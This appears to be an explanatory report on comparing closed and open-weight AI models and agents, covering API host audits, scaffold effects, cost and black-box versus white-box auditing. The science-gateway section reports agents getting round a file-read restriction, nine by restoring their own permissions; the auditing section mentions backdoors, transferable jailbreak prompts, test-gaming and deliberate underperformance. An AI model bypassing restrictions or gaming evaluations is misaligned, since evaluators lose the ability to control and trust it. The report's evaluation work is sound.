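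Evaluators can make their own trusted copy of an open-weight model, but the only trusted copy of a closed model is the vendor's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on companies that resell access to closed models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from the official versions on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. A reseller that passes may still be cheating, since the test covers only the questions asked.

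*Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit that needs no local copy of the model and cost $7.20 in total. It covered 104 endpoints on OpenRouter for 14 open-weight models, where an endpoint is a particular host's version of a particular model. The audit asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each. It then measured how far each endpoint's answers were from those of other hosts claiming to run the same model, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

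The audit tested whether a distance could be due to chance by shuffling the host labels on the answers 1,000 times and recalculating the distance each time. It also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms when there are many tests. Because the audit compared hosts with each other, a fault shared by most of them would look normal.

Compression is hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three statistical tests on compressed models, and none reliably detected when the host used 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. The changes may be too small to matter for many evaluations, but the tests' failure to detect them doesn't prove that they are.

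Honest hosts also differ from each other, which makes a dishonest one harder to spot. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) classified 36 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Eight used 4-bit weights, six ignored the temperature setting, and two added their own system prompt. Some endpoints did more than one of these, and 26 did none. Even the Qwen developer's own endpoint appeared to apply a repetition penalty.

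Their test looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The evaluator runs the real model locally and calculates how surprising it would find each token of the host's answer. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the average surprise the model expects there and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the answer's score is

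$$
z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.
$$

Changing the sampling settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the host if there are more of them than the real model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

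Mei and colleagues simulated hosts that gave 10% of requests to a related model, and tested each with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Longest answer | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 30 tokens | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 400 tokens | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 400 tokens | 100% |

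The test wrongly flagged the 26 ordinary endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. The team also adjusted two older methods, including an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. After that adjustment, neither method detected any of the substitutions in the short-answer settings.

The new test also misses some substitutions. When the older Qwen model came from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. On short answers, the test flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in no more than 1.3% of audits. The test can often detect a different model, but it is little help in detecting a compressed copy of the right one.

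*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more direct solution, the trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that could prove which model a host is running. Hosts would have to adopt it and accept some loss of speed.

### What a second team can settle

Having the weights guarantees that another team can test the same model again, but not that it will get the same score. The second team therefore needs to know how much the first team's results varied between runs. Alisch and colleagues' ten runs give a later team a range to compare with. If they had published a single score, a later team couldn't tell whether a two-point gap was more than ordinary variation between runs.

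The weights are most valuable when the two teams get different results. The second team can restore the original chat template, change the precision, or move the model from a rented host to its own machines, one change at a time, until the results match. It may find that the scaffold caused the difference, not the model. Nobody can run these checks on a closed model that has been retired.

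## How can closed and open agents be compared fairly?

When Gou and colleagues tested research agents on *Mind2Web 2*, OpenAI Deep Research fully succeeded on 28% of the tasks, and the only open-source system, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, succeeded on 11%. The two agents use different models, scaffolds, tools and sources of information, and they may use very different amounts of computation on each task. Someone choosing between the two agents can use the 17-point difference as it is, but it doesn't show how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because any of these factors might have caused the gap.

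### Splitting a gap between two agents

Suppose evaluators test a closed product and an open agent as their makers ship them, then run each agent's model in a shared scaffold with the same tools, information and budget. The scores here are invented.

| What the evaluators ran | Score |
|---|---|
| Closed product, as sold | 70 |
| Closed product's model, in the shared scaffold | 62 |
| Open agent's model, in the shared scaffold | 55 |
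| Open agent, as released | 60 |

The closed product leads by 10 points. Its model leads by 7 in the shared scaffold, and the other 3 come from the packaging, meaning everything around the model. The closed product's own packaging adds 8 points to what its model scores in the shared scaffold, and the open agent's adds 5:

$$
70-60=\underbrace{(62-55)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{(70-62)-(60-55)}_{\text{packaging}}=7+3.
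$$

This calculation needs the second row of the table, which requires access to the closed model outside its product. With a web-only agent, evaluators have only the 70 and the 60, so they cannot divide the difference into its parts.

The answer also depends on which scaffold the two models share. If they had shared the open agent's own scaffold and the closed model had scored 63 in it, the model would account for 3 points and the packaging for 7. Both calculations are correct, because one model's advantage over another can be larger in some scaffolds than in others.

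### AlphaEval: six models in four products

For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies, such as choosing which of 24 job applicants to interview or finding the cheapest set of circuit boards that meets a list of requirements. They ran three closed and three open-weight models inside four commercial products, using each product's command-line version. They pinned the product versions and ran everything in isolated containers. Testing all 24 combinations would have cost too much, so they chose 14, favouring those that companies use.

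| Model | Weights | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 50.78 | | 49.92 | |
| GLM-5 | Open | 48.70 | 49.85 | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 43.90 | 43.09 | | |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | 40.89 | | | |

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the product matters as much as the model holds for two models. Opus 4.6's score varied by 11 points between products and GPT-5.2's by 15, but the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each varied by only about one point. In Claude Code, the one product that ran all six models, their scores spanned 25 points.

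The best closed combination, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, beat the best open-weight one, GLM-5 in Codex, by 14.56 points. Because both models ran in both products, there are two ways to split this gap. One is to compare the models in Codex, and the other is to compare them in Claude Code:

$$
\begin{aligned}
14.56 &= \underbrace{(53.45-49.85)}_{\text{model, in Codex}}+\underbrace{(64.41-53.45)}_{\text{product, with Opus}} = 3.60+10.96,\\
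14.56 &= \underbrace{(64.41-48.70)}_{\text{model, in Claude Code}}+\underbrace{(48.70-49.85)}_{\text{product, with GLM-5}} = 15.71-1.15.
\end{aligned}
$$

The difference in models accounts for either a quarter of the gap or slightly more than all of it, depending on whether they are compared in Codex or Claude Code. An evaluator who ran only Codex would have reported that the best open-weight model nearly matched Opus, while one who ran only Claude Code would have reported a wide lead for Opus.

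Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Lu and colleagues repeated only one combination, running Opus in Claude Code three times. They give its 95% interval as ±1.83 points, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of the three runs. The usual formula for so few runs gives about ±4.5. If the other combinations vary as much, chance could explain Opus's 3.6-point lead over GLM-5 in Codex and the small differences between Opus's scores in Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, but the 15.7-point lead is too large to be chance.

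Opus 4.6 also graded many of the tasks it competed on. In a sample of 1,000 grading decisions, its grades matched those of two human experts 85.0% and 89.7% of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other (84.7%). This suggests the grading is reliable overall, but it doesn't rule out a slight bias toward Opus's own answers.

Each product combines a scaffold, a set of tools and a system prompt, so these results can't show which part of Claude Code helped Opus.

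### Giving every agent the same library

A research agent can outscore its rivals because it reasons better or because it can search papers they can't. To tell these apart, evaluators have to supply the search tools themselves. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), did this for scientific research in *AstaBench*. The suite has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a small research project from start to finish. The team tested 57 agents from 22 classes, where a class is one agent design that can run with different models.

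AstaBench comes with search tools for a large collection of scientific papers, and each test has a cut-off date. In the paper-finding test, for example, the tools return only papers from before June 1, 2025. An agent tested two years later therefore can't benefit from newer papers, some of which might discuss the benchmark's own questions.

Developers may give their agents tools other than those supplied, and the leaderboard labels each agent accordingly. "Standard" agents use only the supplied tools. Agents with a "custom interface" have their own tools but search the same date-limited collection, or run code in an equivalent environment. All other agents are labeled "fully custom".

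A separate label describes how open the agent is.

| Openness label | What outsiders can get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, open-weight | The agent's code and the model's weights | OpenSciLM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model |
| Open-source, closed-weight | The agent's code | Asta v0, Ai2's own research agent |
| Closed source, API available | Answers, through software | FutureHouse Falcon |
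| Closed and UI only | Answers, through a website or app | Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review |

A dagger marks any model that the evaluators did not pin to a dated version. GPT-5 has a dagger in some of Ai2's own agents, so an agent with open-source code can still use an unpinned model.

Elicit and SciSpace are commercial research assistants that had no API. They are on the leaderboard because both companies chose to submit answers to ScholarQA-CS2, a test with 100 questions that need long, referenced answers. Elicit submitted its answers in April 2025 and SciSpace in June. Bragg and colleagues stored the answers and wrote a small program that returns the matching one for each benchmark question. Anyone can rescore these answers, but nobody can ask those versions of the products new questions. Neither product has a score on the suite's multiple-choice literature test because the evaluators needed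 an API to run it. Outsiders also can't check whether a company submitted its first set of answers or its best.

Two of Ai2's open-source agents also have stored answers, as closed products do. Asta Panda and Asta CodeScientist have them for the research projects because Ai2 had not yet built their code into the suite.

According to an appendix, the team tested OpenAI Deep Research by querying the o3-deep-research model through OpenAI's API. The score therefore describes the API version, not the better-known ChatGPT feature. The results table also lists two other models beside it, o4-mini-deep-research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no explanation in the appendix.

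| Agent on ScholarQA-CS2 | Openness | Tools | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with tables (o3) | Open-source, closed-weight | Custom interface | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| Elicit | UI only | Fully custom | 85.5 | Unknown |
| SciSpace Deep Review | UI only | Fully custom | 84.6 | Unknown |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | Open-source, closed-weight | Standard | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | API | Fully custom | 79.4 | $1.80 |
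| OpenSciLM (Llama 3.1 8B) | Open-source, open-weight | Custom interface | 58.0 | $0.004 |

ReAct is a very simple scaffold in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. With GPT-5 and the standard tools, it matched OpenAI Deep Research at about a fifth of the cost. The comparison does not clearly favour either side. OpenAI's agent could search the whole web, which may have helped it, but it might also have lost credit for good sources outside the benchmark's collection.

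The grading can also penalize closed products for their display format. A claim earns full marks for its citation only if the answer quotes supporting text from the source, and half marks if the judge can confirm the claim only from the cited paper's title. A product that links to its sources without quoting them therefore loses marks. Bragg and colleagues say that the citation marks explain the lead of the top three systems. Experts they asked to rank answers consistently disliked Elicit's, despite its high score.

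The grading criteria also come partly from the systems being compared. For each question, a language model collected the important points from ten systems' answers, and the judge checked every answer for those points. When the team rebuilt the criteria without a given system's answers, three of the five systems they tried lost about 2.5 points on this part of the score, while OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity's agent lost less than one point. A new agent may therefore have a small disadvantage against systems whose answers were used to set the criteria.

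BrowseComp-Plus (2025) applies the idea of a shared library to general web research. It takes difficult questions from OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and lets the evaluator choose the search engine. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that matches meaning, so changing the search engine raised the same model's score by 14 points.

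BrowseComp-Plus can test an agent only if the evaluator can replace its search tool. This excludes finished products that many people use, such as Elicit, Operator and the Deep Research feature on ChatGPT's website, because they use their own search methods. Evaluators can still access closed models such as GPT-5 through an API and compare them with open-weight models.

### AstaBench's scores in 2025 and 2026

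In the 2025 results, the best agent with both open code and open weights was Smolagents Coder running Llama 4 Scout, which scored 11.1% overall. Smolagents Coder is a scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python. The best open-source agent with closed models, Asta v0, scored 53.0%. Smolagents Coder scored 38.1% with Claude Sonnet 4, so replacing the model accounts for 27.0 points of the 41.9-point gap, and the change of agent for the other 14.9.

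The 11.1% is poor evidence about open-weight models in general, because Llama 4 Scout was the only one the team tried in agents that could attempt every task. It wasn't an especially strong choice either, since it ranked 20th of 21 open-weight models at building workflows in a November 2026 science-gateway study, described below.

Asta v0 scored nine points higher than the next best agent, ReAct with GPT-5, which scored 44.0%. Nearly all of that difference came from the research projects, where Asta v0 scored 68.8% and ReAct scored 36.1%. Asta v0 used fully custom tools for these projects and spent $12.57 per problem, compared with 49 cents for ReAct. On the other three categories, Asta v0 averaged 47.7% and ReAct averaged 46.7%.

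Newer models have since overtaken Asta v0 with the simple scaffold. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), published on April 30, gives these results for models running in ReAct:

| Model in ReAct | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

All six models are closed, so this round doesn't show whether open-weight models have caught up since 2025.

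Vendors had meanwhile retired two models that graded the answers. Ai2 replaced them with newer versions and rescored the earlier results on the affected tests, which it could do because it had kept the agents' outputs. The new judge for research projects is noticeably stricter about fabricated results and placeholder code, yet the update gives Asta v0 the same 53.0% as before. If that score predates the new judge, the newer models' lead over Asta v0 is larger than it looks. The judge is also a Claude model, and Claude Opus 4.7 does best on research projects.

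Small changes to the wording of tasks can also affect scores. An October 2025 note in *AstaBench* (2025), Ai2's launch post for the benchmark, describes version 0.3.1, which had clearer instructions for the paper-search tasks. General-purpose agents improved on one of these tasks because the new instructions better matched the scoring criteria. Specialised agents may already have been following criteria that the old instructions left out. General-purpose agents' scores from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable.

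### Matching the cost

An agent can often buy a higher score. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent. If it tries five times and gives the majority answer, it will be right with probability

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68.
$$

The same model scores eight points higher at five times the cost. If one vendor's product does this out of users' sight and its rival doesn't, the difference between their scores partly reflects how much each spends.

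AstaBench records how many tokens each agent uses and converts them to dollars with a frozen price list, so an agent doesn't look cheaper just because it was tested after a price cut. When Ai2 updates the list, it recalculates every agent's cost. The calculation includes caching discounts, which vendors give for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, but not discounts for slower service. Agents benefit greatly from caching because they resend their growing history at every step.

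Some leaderboards include caching discounts when they calculate an agent's cost, but Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* ignores them. If 90% of an agent's input is repeated, and repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, caching reduces the input bill to $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$ of the full price. The same agent could then appear about five times as expensive on a leaderboard that ignores caching as on one that includes it.

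Price per token is a poor guide to price per task. On AstaBench, Llama 4 Scout cost much less per token than OpenAI's o3, but in ReAct it cost $0.68 per problem, compared with $0.16 for o3. Weaker models often took more steps or got stuck in loops.

Evaluators can give every agent the same budget, but some agents would run out just before finishing. The usual alternative is to plot score against cost and find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored five points higher than GPT-5.5 but averaged $3.54 per problem, compared with $1.61. Both are on the frontier, so the choice between them depends on how much the extra five points are worth to the user.

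Neither method works well for products sold by subscription, because these have no price per question. AstaBench leaves the cost of Elicit and SciSpace blank. Evaluators can record the time taken and the subscription plan, but two agents that both take ten minutes may use very different amounts of computing.

### Open-weight models in a science gateway

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, compared closed and open-weight models inside a working product, PegasusAI Studio. Scientists describe an analysis in a chat on this website, and an agent writes the files needed to run it across many computers. The agent relies on "skills", packaged instructions for recurring jobs, which the developers wrote with Claude. The developers wanted to offer the service free with an open-weight model, but didn't know whether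 the skills would still work.

The test software sent requests through the product's own chat API, so every model had the scaffold, tools and instructions that a real user would get. Of the 17 tasks, 12 were building tasks that required a complete set of files, and five tested judgement, such as finding the cause of a failed run. GPT-5.6 graded the results from 0 to 1. The team ran each of the 21 open-weight models once on every task, later ran Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison, and then repeated the building tasks with Claude and three of the open-weight models.

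| Model | Building score, first trial | Average of repeated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.786 | 0.820 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.678 | 0.761 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| qwen-3.8-27b | 0.624 | 0.578 |

The best open-weight model with repeated trials trailed Claude by 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.10. The gap between Claude and the best open-weight model overall could be smaller, because the two open-weight models that led after one trial were too slow to be considered for repeat trials. One of those two, GLM-5, also had a time limit three times as long as the others'.

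The repeats show that a single trial per task can establish little. DeepSeek's average rose by 0.083, almost twice the gap between the fifth-best and sixth-best models after the first round.

It is unclear which side the skills favoured. The developers wrote them with Claude, but revised them after seeing open-weight models fail, and then measured the revised skills on the same tasks. One instruction gave a project's destination as an absolute path when the file tool expected a relative one. After the developers corrected it, a Qwen model put its files in the right place in three trials out of four, up from none. An evaluator who had not read the failed runs would have attributed the failures to the model.

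Most users will see a gap larger than 0.06, because the gateway's default model, qwen-3.8-27b, trails Claude by 0.24. It also stopped without writing any files in 13 of its 36 building trials. The gateway's developers chose it because several research networks offer Qwen models, so the service can switch if one provider fails. This was a reasonable concern, as three of the 21 models disappeared or stopped responding during the study.

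The open-weight models also came from four providers, whose serving choices can affect a score. An evaluator with enough hardware can remove those differences by hosting the weights itself. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025, it ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own servers. It couldn't do the same with GPT-5, so any filters or hidden settings in OpenAI's service could still have affected GPT-5's results.

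A shared environment can also produce a far larger gap. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 closed and open models the same Linux desktop and 275 data-science tasks. The agents had to read the screen and operate programs such as a code editor and a web browser, whereas agents in the science gateway worked with files and a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.70% of the tasks, and every open model completed less than 1%, or at most two tasks. Scores this close to zero show that the open models couldn't use that desktop, but they are a poor measure of the models' skill at data analysis, because an agent that can't operate the editor never gets to the analysis.

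### Faults that look like weak models

During the gateway study, Thareja and colleagues recorded 82 technical defects that could have changed a score. Two language models independently classified the defects using fixed definitions. They classified 55 as defects in the test software or the grader, and 41 of the 82 as having at first looked like failures of the model being tested.

In one case, the test software failed to recognise that Claude had asked a question and ended the trial. Claude scored 0.179 on an automatic check of the files, then 0.971 after the team fixed the fault and reran the task. In another case, the test machine lacked a setting needed to build software containers, so all 33 first-round trials that reached that stage failed. The team later rebuilt the saved projects on a corrected machine without calling any model, and 27 of the 33 builds succeeded.

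A flawed experiment on the skills' example files seemed to show that the examples helped. The team made the files unreadable in 48 trials and compared these with 48 trials under normal conditions. With the files unreadable, scores on the automatic check were 0.095 lower, a statistically significant drop ($p=0.026$), and all four models did worse.

The tool logs then showed that agents had read the forbidden files in 13 of the 48 trials. In nine, the agent had restored its own permission to read them, which it could do because it ran under the same user account as the test software. In the other four, the agent had found another copy of the files. The agents were probably not trying to cheat, since their instructions told them to start by reading a template.

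The team repeated the experiment with the files locked by an administrator account. Agents tried to read them in all 48 trials but never succeeded. The average score changed by only 0.009 (interval −0.046 to 0.063), so any benefit from the examples was too small to detect. The original drop had come from eight very low-scoring trials, seven of which had ended before the agent wrote anything.

Comparisons of closed and open agents depend on restrictions such as "no web search" or "only these papers". If one agent obeys a restriction and another gets around it, the comparison is unfair, and evaluators can't tell from the scores. Evaluators who use their own scaffold can enforce the restriction and check the logs. With a website, they may only be able to ask the agent to comply, as the Stanford team did when it told Gemini not to search.

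### Does a shared scaffold handicap some agents?

Companies that sell agents can object that a shared scaffold is unfair to them because they develop the model and its software together, and a test that separates the two does not measure the product they sell.

A shared scaffold can put models in roughly the right order while badly underestimating what one of them can do. Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, ran many models in common scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 then did far better on CORE-Bench in a scaffold that used Claude Code than it had in HAL's own, although part of the gain came from correcting grading errors by hand. The Princeton team now considers the benchmark solved, whereas results from the shared scaffold had suggested that it was still difficult. Even so, different scaffolds ranked models more consistently on CORE-Bench Hard than on the other benchmarks.

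Even a scaffold as simple as the ReAct loop can favour some models over others. On AstaBench, GPT-5 did much better than o3 on some tasks with ReAct, but several of Ai2's specialised agents got worse when switched to GPT-5. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work. If so, ReAct gives GPT-5 an advantage over models trained for a different routine.

A model doesn't always perform best in its own company's product. In *AlphaEval*, GPT-5.2 scored seven points higher in GitHub Copilot than in OpenAI's Codex. METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly improved on METR's standard scaffolds. A vendor may design its product to be fast, cheap or cautious, and a benchmark may not measure any of these qualities.

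Evaluators could avoid the objection by testing each model only in its maker's own product. The scores would help someone choose between the products, but a tie wouldn't show that the models were equally good, since one product might be making up for a weaker model.

The objection is right about using a shared scaffold to rate a finished product. It is weaker against using one to compare models, provided that evaluators try more than one scaffold. The most informative small test is to run both models in both products, as *AlphaEval* did with Opus and GLM-5. The four scores show whether one model's advantage depends on the product. With only two or three scores, an evaluator has to assume that it doesn't. A vendor can prevent this test by offering its model only in its own product. The fair course is then to publish the product's score and report the model's contribution as unknown.

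### What to record

Bragg and colleagues' principles for testing agents include accounting for cost and tools, and Zhang and colleagues call for every agent score to come with a description of the agent's scaffold. *Evaluation Cards* adds another item to report, the model access that a test requires. The details an evaluator can record depend on the access mode.

| Access mode | Identity of the agent | Conditions | Evidence to keep |
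|---|---|---|---|
| Website only | Product, subscription plan, displayed model name, dates | Memory and search switches, location, rules for human help | Full answers, screen recordings, cited pages |
| Plug-in | As above, with the plug-in's name and version | Who chose the plug-in, and when | The tool's own log, if the evaluator runs it |
| Vendor's command-line product | Program release and requested model | Permissions, reasoning effort, time and step limits | Program's log, files before and after |
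| API | Dated model name and exact scaffold code | Prompts, tools, effort, settings that the API ignores | Every request and response, token counts |
| Open weights, rented | Model, host, dates, stated precision | Chat template and sampling settings requested | As for an API, with any check against a trusted copy |
| Open weights, self-hosted | Digests of the weights and template, serving software, hardware | All sampling settings and seeds | Full traces, including reasoning |

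In every mode, the record should also include the benchmark's version, the exact judge model, the number of runs, and the cost or time per task. AstaBench's scores shifted when Ai2 changed the task instructions, and its judge models became unavailable within a year.

Evaluators should also note which parts the compared agents shared. AstaBench's two labels briefly cover openness and tools, but not time limits, which differed between models in the gateway study. It also helps to record how the evaluator enforced any restriction, such as a ban on web search, and whether the logs contain attempts to get around it.

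## What can evaluators find only with deeper access?

Evaluators mostly need an agent's outputs to measure how often it succeeds. They may also want to know whether it can do something nobody has seen it do, whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or why it did something harmful. Researchers disagree about how far evaluators can answer these questions from outputs alone.

### The dispute over black-box audits

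Casper and colleagues argue against relying on outputs, first because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. They may miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

White-box methods let auditors search more directly. An auditor can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, or alter the model's activations without finding a prompt at all. Some of the prompts found with gradients look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Auditors without the weights can get part of this benefit, because attacks developed on an open-weight model sometimes also work on closed ones, as they did on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

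Outputs can also mislead auditors. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. If a filter blocks harmful answers, the auditor can't tell how the model would behave without it. The model's own explanations are little help because they often don't match how it reached its answers.

Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests might find cases of pandering, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. In practice, an auditor could try only some classifiers, and a better one might succeed.

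Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She accepts that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts or say much about how to repair it, but doesn't think they should. In her view, auditors should determine whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find out where. Giving both jobs to the same people would create a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to find problems they could fix.

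O'Neil also denies that auditors have to guess at inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how a system treated real people. If the system consistently passes a good range of discrimination tests, she doesn't care about its internal reasoning. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to establish that a model does the right thing for the right reason.

O'Neil's approach suits systems that have already made many similar decisions, such as screening job applicants. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools require auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, which they can do without the model's weights. The approach is less useful for a new agent with no history, or for failures too rare to appear in the records. O'Neil's audits also rely on data from the company, which regulators sometimes require it to provide. Auditors can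 therefore learn more than an outsider could by querying the system, and some of this data would arguably count as outside-the-box access.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum because the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave differently. Evaluators therefore can't learn how the finished model behaves by inspecting either one, and have to query the model itself. Cen and Alur overstate the case when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The Stanford audit found that websites and APIs give different answers, and a model may also act differently during a test.

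Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which promoted emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public learned of them from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weighting might have questioned it sooner.

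As O'Neil points out, outputs are enough to decide whether a hiring system has favoured men in the cases it has handled. But Casper and colleagues are right that outputs can't establish the worst a system could do, since no finite number of harmless answers can rule out a harmful one. Inspecting data or code can't replace running the system, as Cen and Alur note.

### What queries alone can find

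Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how much an auditor can learn without the weights. They trained eight small models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 flawed copies, some of which underestimated the risk for a group of patients or reversed the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times and could see only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed copies. A script that Liu and Yang had written for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

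GPT-6 Astra audited two unflawed neural networks both with and without access to their weights. Its simplified formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs with the weights and 94.7% without them. The weights therefore added almost nothing to its description of these networks, but because neither network had a flaw, the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would have helped it find one.

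GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor can catch these errors with further queries.

Such models are easy to audit with black-box access because each takes 25 inputs and returns one number, and an auditor can request many predictions at once. A language model is harder to audit this way because it accepts any text, and someone may have trained it to hide the flaw.

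### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, it can solve at least those 40, provided it hadn't already seen the answers. The 60 failures are harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or it may have misunderstood the format, refused, or deliberately underperformed. A different prompt or some extra training might turn failures into successes.

Suppose an evaluator could get performance out of a model with any prompt in a set $P$ or any fine-tuning method in a set $F$. If $s_e$ is the score with method $e$, then, ignoring noise,

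$$
\max_{e\in P}s_e\;\le\;\max_{e\in P\cup F}s_e .
$$

Evaluators who can only write prompts measure the capabilities that prompting elicits. For an open-weight model, the capabilities that fine-tuning can elicit matter more, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the results of prompting are closer to what customers can achieve.

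In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) measured small open-weight models before and after light training. One of their benchmarks asks a model to diagnose hospital patients from their records. The training had two stages, both using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In the first, the model practised on a single question with a known answer. In the second, it answered each benchmark question many times, and the training rewarded its most frequent answer without using the answer key.

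Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, worse than random guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. To check whether models were merely adapting to the particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of a mathematics benchmark and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

Direct testing also distorted comparisons between models. In published results, versions of a Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned for reasoning by various teams beat the original by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave the original and the fine-tuned versions the same light training, the gap almost disappeared. In a separate comparison of open-weight models, such training raised the rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks from 0.58 to 0.91. The extra training increased the time needed to evaluate one very small model from 19 minutes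 to 126.

When Wang and Heckel skipped the method's first stage, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because rewarding agreement also rewards giving the same answer every time. Majority voting also doesn't suit code generation, and Wang and Heckel didn't test agents.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the ability was there all along. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that training can either bring out a latent ability or teach a new one, and both raise accuracy. It proposes measuring how much information the model absorbs. For training examples with inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the measure is

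$$
\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_n(y_i\mid x_i),
$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples and $p_n$ is the final model. The first sum is how surprising each answer was when the model reached it, and the second is how surprising the same answers are at the end. A latent ability may need very little data to bring out, so a large gain from a few bits suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. This calculation requires the model's probabilities as well as the ability to train it.

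Fine-tuning can also fail to raise a score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes fine-tuning a dated snapshot of GPT-4o on 72 records of how two top performers had researched their answers. The fine-tuned model did no better than the original model did when asked directly. Different training might have worked, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o had reached its limit.

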